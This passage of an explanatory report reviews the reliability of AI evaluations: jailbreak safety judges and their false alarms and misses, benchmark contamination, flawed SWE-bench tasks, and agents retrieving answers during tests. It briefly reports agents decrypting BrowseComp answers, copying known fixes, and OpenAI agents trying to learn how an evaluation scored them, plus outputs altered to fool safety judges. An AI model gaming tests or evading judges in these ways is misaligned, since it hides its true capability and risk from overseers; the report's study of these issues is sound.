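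Estimated agreement among the researchers was 53% before the discussions and without the filter for confidence, so the human figure of 77% applies to unusually clear cases. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong estimated that people had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had little room to reason and no web search.

### False alarms in safety tests

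Many safety tests report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the test counts the model as complying with. An attack is an input designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Since people can't read all the outputs, a judge decides which ones are harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked such judges against human labels. They used several kinds of attack to try to get four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to comply with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The ratings measured willingness to comply, so harmful instructions still counted even if they wouldn't work.

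One judge had already flagged all 6,642 outputs as harmful. People agreed on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper's text swaps the two percentages and gives 78% as the harmful share, but the counts are clear.)

Schwinn and colleagues then ran four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers also calculated how often a judge called JailJudge would score a random harmful output above a random harmless one. For Llama's outputs, this rate ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack, so changing the judge's threshold would not have helped much.

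These results don't show that safety judges do no better than chance in general. People labelled only outputs that one judge had already flagged as harmful, so easy cases, such as plain refusals, are mostly missing. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a more ordinary mix of 100 outputs and found that HarmBench's judge was right on 83% and Llama Guard 3 on 92%. Schwinn and colleagues also tested both judges. But attack success rates count only flagged outputs, so errors on those outputs matter most for the published figures. Because Schwinn and colleagues used only flagged outputs, they couldn't measure how much harm the first judge missed. Their study also didn't include the large commercial models.

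Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

Multiplying a reported rate of 60% by a precision of 50% gives a corrected rate of 30%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. Precision varies with the attack and the model, so researchers have to measure it for each combination by having people label a sample of the flagged outputs.

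The formula leaves out harm that the judge missed. If 10% of the requests that the test counted as failed attacks had actually succeeded, the true rate in the example would be 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 34%. The formula also assumes one flagged output per request. With three flagged outputs, each with an independent 50% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

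False alarms add up when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless responses and a model gives 1,000 harmless responses to a request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Standard practice would then count the attack as a success. One method in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, at which point a false alarm is almost certain. Other methods use a judge's score to choose the next attempt, so they may find the judge's mistakes rather than the model's weaknesses.

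Using several judges does not reliably correct their errors. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. Schwinn and colleagues also selected the 41 requests that judges handled best, which raised average accuracy to 70%, but a model's results on those requests may not carry over to the ones left out.

### Harm that judges miss

A low attack success rate can be wrong too. Eiras and colleagues took 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs and had a model rewrite them in different styles. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels gave the same label in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting hardly changed which outputs were harmful. But when the outputs were rewritten in a storytelling style, HarmBench's judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. The share missed rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, a judge from Google,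 and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but wrongly flagged more harmless outputs. Rewriting the outputs as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

With 50 harmful outputs, the largest change amounts to 12 mistakes. Deliberate manipulation had a much stronger effect. When Eiras and colleagues altered outputs to mislead the judge but left the harmful content in place, WildGuard missed all 50, although it had been the most accurate of the four judges on the originals. A model that writes in an unusual style could therefore look safer than it is, even if nobody intended it.

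In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released a tool from the research organisation RAND that runs checks of this kind on any judge. It changes the layout, wording or length of some labelled outputs, which should not change the verdict, and rewrites others so that the verdict should reverse. None of the general models they tested as judges was reliable throughout. On HarmBench, verdicts matched the expected label in only 50% to 62% of cases after layout changes. They matched in only 68% of cases when the outputs were unchanged, so much of the shortfall did not come from the layout changes.

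The trial used 10 to 16 items per benchmark, too few to rank the judges. Unlike the other safety studies here, it included records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. Dev and colleagues edited 16 such records to contain a violation and 16 to contain none. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged one clean record. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. Each made six mistakes, but an agent would tend to look safer with Claude as the judge than with Gemini.

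## What did the contamination paper warn of, and what has been found since?

Sainz and colleagues warned that a model's exposure to a benchmark can ruin an experiment, but the extent of the damage depends on what the model saw in training.

| What the model saw | Example | What this undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the people who labelled the data | ACE05, which requires a licence but has its guidelines online | Claims that the model did the task with few or no examples |
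| The raw text without labels | MultiCoNER 2, built from Wikipedia | Results on any labels that the text itself gives away |
| Labels of the training or development split | CoNLL-2003 | Claims of few or no examples, but not comparisons with models that learned from the same splits |
| Labels of the test split | Several benchmarks in C4, a collection of web text | The whole experiment |

Raw text can reveal more about a benchmark's answers than one would expect. For example, the task in MultiCoNER 2 is to find and classify names, and Wikipedia's links already mark where many names begin and end.

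Sainz and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the start of CoNLL-2003's training split, and it reproduced the lines with their labels, beginning with "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb". Two coding models, WizardCoder and GitHub Copilot, could also recite the opening. Under the paper's scheme, ChatGPT's recitation undermines any claim that it can label names "zero-shot", or without seeing examples. It doesn't invalidate a comparison with a program that learned from the same training split, and it gives no evidence about whether ChatGPT saw the test split.

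### How exposure happens and how to measure it

A model can be exposed to a benchmark at three stages. The first is pre-training, when it learns from huge amounts of web text and benchmarks slip in by accident. The developers of GPT-3 admitted that a bug in their filter had let several through. Sainz and colleagues considered fine-tuning, the later training on selected examples, less risky because researchers usually document that data. But small models often learn from the output of larger ones and can pick up leaked material that way. The third stage comes after release, when a company trains on what users type, including test questions that researchers have entered. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination worsened sharply within a month, in base models as well as in later training.

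If the training data is public, Sainz and colleagues propose measuring the percentage of the benchmark that appears in it. For closed models, they propose a test of memory. The researcher gives the model a few consecutive examples from the dataset and checks whether it continues with the next one:

degree of contamination = examples the model reproduces / all examples in the dataset

If a model reproduces 120 of 1,000 examples, its degree of contamination is 12%. Sainz and colleagues leave open whether a model that reproduces no examples is uncontaminated. A model that hasn't memorised a benchmark may gain nothing from having seen it, but they call this speculation.

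The contamination paper called on the field to develop automatic ways to detect whether models had been exposed to benchmark data, build a public registry of cases with the evidence, and use these tools when planning experiments. It also called for reviewers to look for contamination and flag published papers whose conclusions it affects.

### Protecting tests and recording leaks

In another EMNLP 2023 paper, *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) recommended ways to prevent contamination. They advised benchmark makers to encrypt published test data and forbid others to distribute derived versions. They wanted researchers to refuse to test closed models unless the company lets them exclude their data from training. They also recommended avoiding questions that appear online with their solutions, and publishing the web page around any question taken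 from the internet. These measures assume that everyone involved wants uncontaminated tests.

Encrypting a benchmark's answers keeps readable copies out of a web crawl, but it may not stop a capable agent from decrypting them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that during a web-research test called BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark, found the key in public code and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

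The registry came out of a 2024 workshop on contamination. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collects 566 entries. Its abstract gives the number of contaminated sources as 91, but the body gives 42 sources and 91 datasets, so the 91 in the abstract probably refers to datasets. The registry lists more than twenty evaluation sets under GPT-3, whose developers had published their own contamination analysis. Models are harder to list when their developers disclose nothing, so a model's absence from the registry is weak evidence that it is uncontaminated.

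### When does exposure raise scores?

Early reports reached different conclusions about how much contamination matters. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared exam scores with and without the exposed questions. The differences were mostly small and went in both directions, so the company concluded that contamination had not distorted the overall results. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found exposure of 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy was significantly higher with exposure on two of them, ARC and HellaSwag, but exposure made little difference on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

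Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, argued that many such reports had sorted the questions badly. They searched the training data of seven open models, four from the Llama 1 family and three from the Pythia family, for text from 13 benchmarks. Their method, ConTAM, judges a way of detecting contamination by the advantage that the flagged questions seem to give:

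estimated gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the clean questions

If a model answers 70% of all questions correctly but only 60% of the clean ones, the estimated gain from contamination is 10 points. A search that misses exposed questions leaves them in the clean group, which raises that group's score and lowers the estimated gain. A search that flags harmless stock phrases also makes the difference less clear. The best single measure was the length of the longest matching passage as a share of the question, counting only matches of at least eight tokens. Some earlier studies had required longer matches and so missed many exposed questions.

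For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. It was at least 10 points on three other benchmarks, including MMLU. The larger Pythia models gained roughly 2 to 8 points where contamination had an effect. Even text that appeared only once in the training data could affect scores. Larger models often gained more, except on benchmarks where their high scores left little room to improve.

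These estimates may be too high. For each model and benchmark, the researchers chose the cut-off that made the gap most statistically significant, which favours large gaps. The exposed questions may also have been easier. Settling this would require retraining the models without the exposed text, which is expensive.

ConTAM bears on the question that Sainz and colleagues left open, but doesn't answer it. With a lenient search, up to about 90% of some mathematics and coding benchmarks overlapped with Pythia's training data, yet the models showed no gain. This fits the idea that exposure without memorisation is harmless, although the overlaps may not have been real contamination. But some Llama models seemed to benefit from partial matches. The study didn't test whether they could recite the questions, but a model could plausibly gain from text that it can't reproduce word for word. So if a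 closed model fails to recite a benchmark when prompted, that is weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated.

### SWE-bench Verified: leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after three experts had checked each task, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

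One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had access to the task and the original fix, and had 15 turns to draw out memorized details from the other model. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's identification number alone, which is hard to explain without exposure to the task in training. The evidence from GPT-5.2 is weaker because its prompt included a hint that revealed much of the problem.

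The probe itself used a model judge to label how serious each leak was. A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer, and people reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks had leaked, so the probe can't be used to correct a score.

The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), a rate that applies only to tasks selected because o3 had trouble with them. Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in this round.

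In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution with any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one original fix had solved three problems, but the description covered only one of them.

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out, because a faulty test can reward memorisation. A model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce the function name that the test demands. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned both an option that the tests required and the software version that introduced it. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, a model that had never seen the fixes could score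 at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further progress would have been hard to interpret.

### SWE-Bench Pro and safety thresholds

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The same probe had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had produced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

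An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. In one task, the description specified a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two. Other tests accepted incomplete fixes, which raises scores.

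If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have reached 80.3%, so some models must have passed broken tasks. The tests may have been lax, or the models may have guessed what the tests required or known the original fix. The rise in the pass rate probably includes real progress, but we can't tell from the score how much.

These errors can affect safety decisions. OpenAI uses capability measurements in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that requires stronger safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds. A score that is too high could trigger safeguards early, which takes time and money, but a score that faulty tests have pushed down is more dangerous because a model could cross a threshold unnoticed. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

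### Finding the answers during a test

A model that has never seen a benchmark in training may still find the answers during the test. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, examined this for Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Jain used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the known fix. Most of these fixes came from the public web, and others from the project's stored history, which included later changes. Jain then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the tests again.

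| Model | Benchmark | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14 points without access, so it could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. The share of answers a model copied is a poor measure of how inflated its score is.

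Cursor has an interest in this result, since it promotes its own benchmark built on private code. But its own model had the largest drop, and others had noticed the same problem. *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, in The Decoder, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already stopped using SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the project history. The research group Epoch AI says in *SWE-bench Verified* that it runs the benchmark of that name without internet access and with the later history removed, though it still labels the benchmark "Flawed".

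Web-research agents need internet access, which makes the problem harder to avoid. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They looked for three kinds of leak: search results that pointed to benchmark-related sites, pages with the question but no answer, and pages with both. On MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions, their main agent found pages with both the question and the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It got about 98% of those right, compared with 84% of those where its search turned up only benchmark-related sites.

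Their headline figure, that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, has weaker support. It comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the 77 without any sign of a leak. But it had found the answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap could easily be due to chance or to differences in how hard the questions were.

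Anthropic reported an even smaller effect in a correction to the system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 4.6. It found 11 cases on BrowseComp in which a team of agents had reached the answer in an unintended way. With the leaks blocked, the agents still solved 8 of the 11, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Agents may also target the scoring. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents tried to learn how an evaluation scored them.

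### Distortion without a leaked test

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, has no fixed test set to leak, because users type in their own questions, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

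Luck can raise such a best score considerably. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest would be about 10 points too high on average. Singh, Nan and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time.

Companies also learn what Arena users ask. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. The researchers tested whether such data helps by training a model on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model had not seen the test questions, so this isn't contamination in the strict sense, but the gain may not carry over to other uses.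 Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and also that their complaint about how rarely Cohere's models appeared had prompted the study.

### Do models still do well on unpublished problems?

The strongest evidence that high scores reflect real ability comes from problems whose answers aren't online. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 such problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a specialist about a day to solve. The answers were numbers that would be hard to guess, so grading didn't depend on a model judge. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. The open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved only 27 with web access and 25 without, so the problems were not easy for every model.

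Several of Astra's answers first looked wrong because they didn't match the experts' solutions. Closer inspection showed that the experts had made subtle mistakes and Astra was right. Without that check, the experts' mistakes would have lowered Astra's score, as faulty tests did in the coding benchmarks.

Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some answers leaked into a company's training data, because some experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions. Many problems were also variations on published calculations, and the models seem to have memorised much of the physics literature. But knowing the literature is part of a physicist's job. The models still had to adapt the method and carry out a new calculation, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain 49 correct solutions out of 50.

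The result shows that the best models can solve new problems of this kind, but it doesn't show how much of a score on SWE-bench Verified comes from ability rather than contamination. The test will also be hard to repeat with later models, because the 50 problems are now public.
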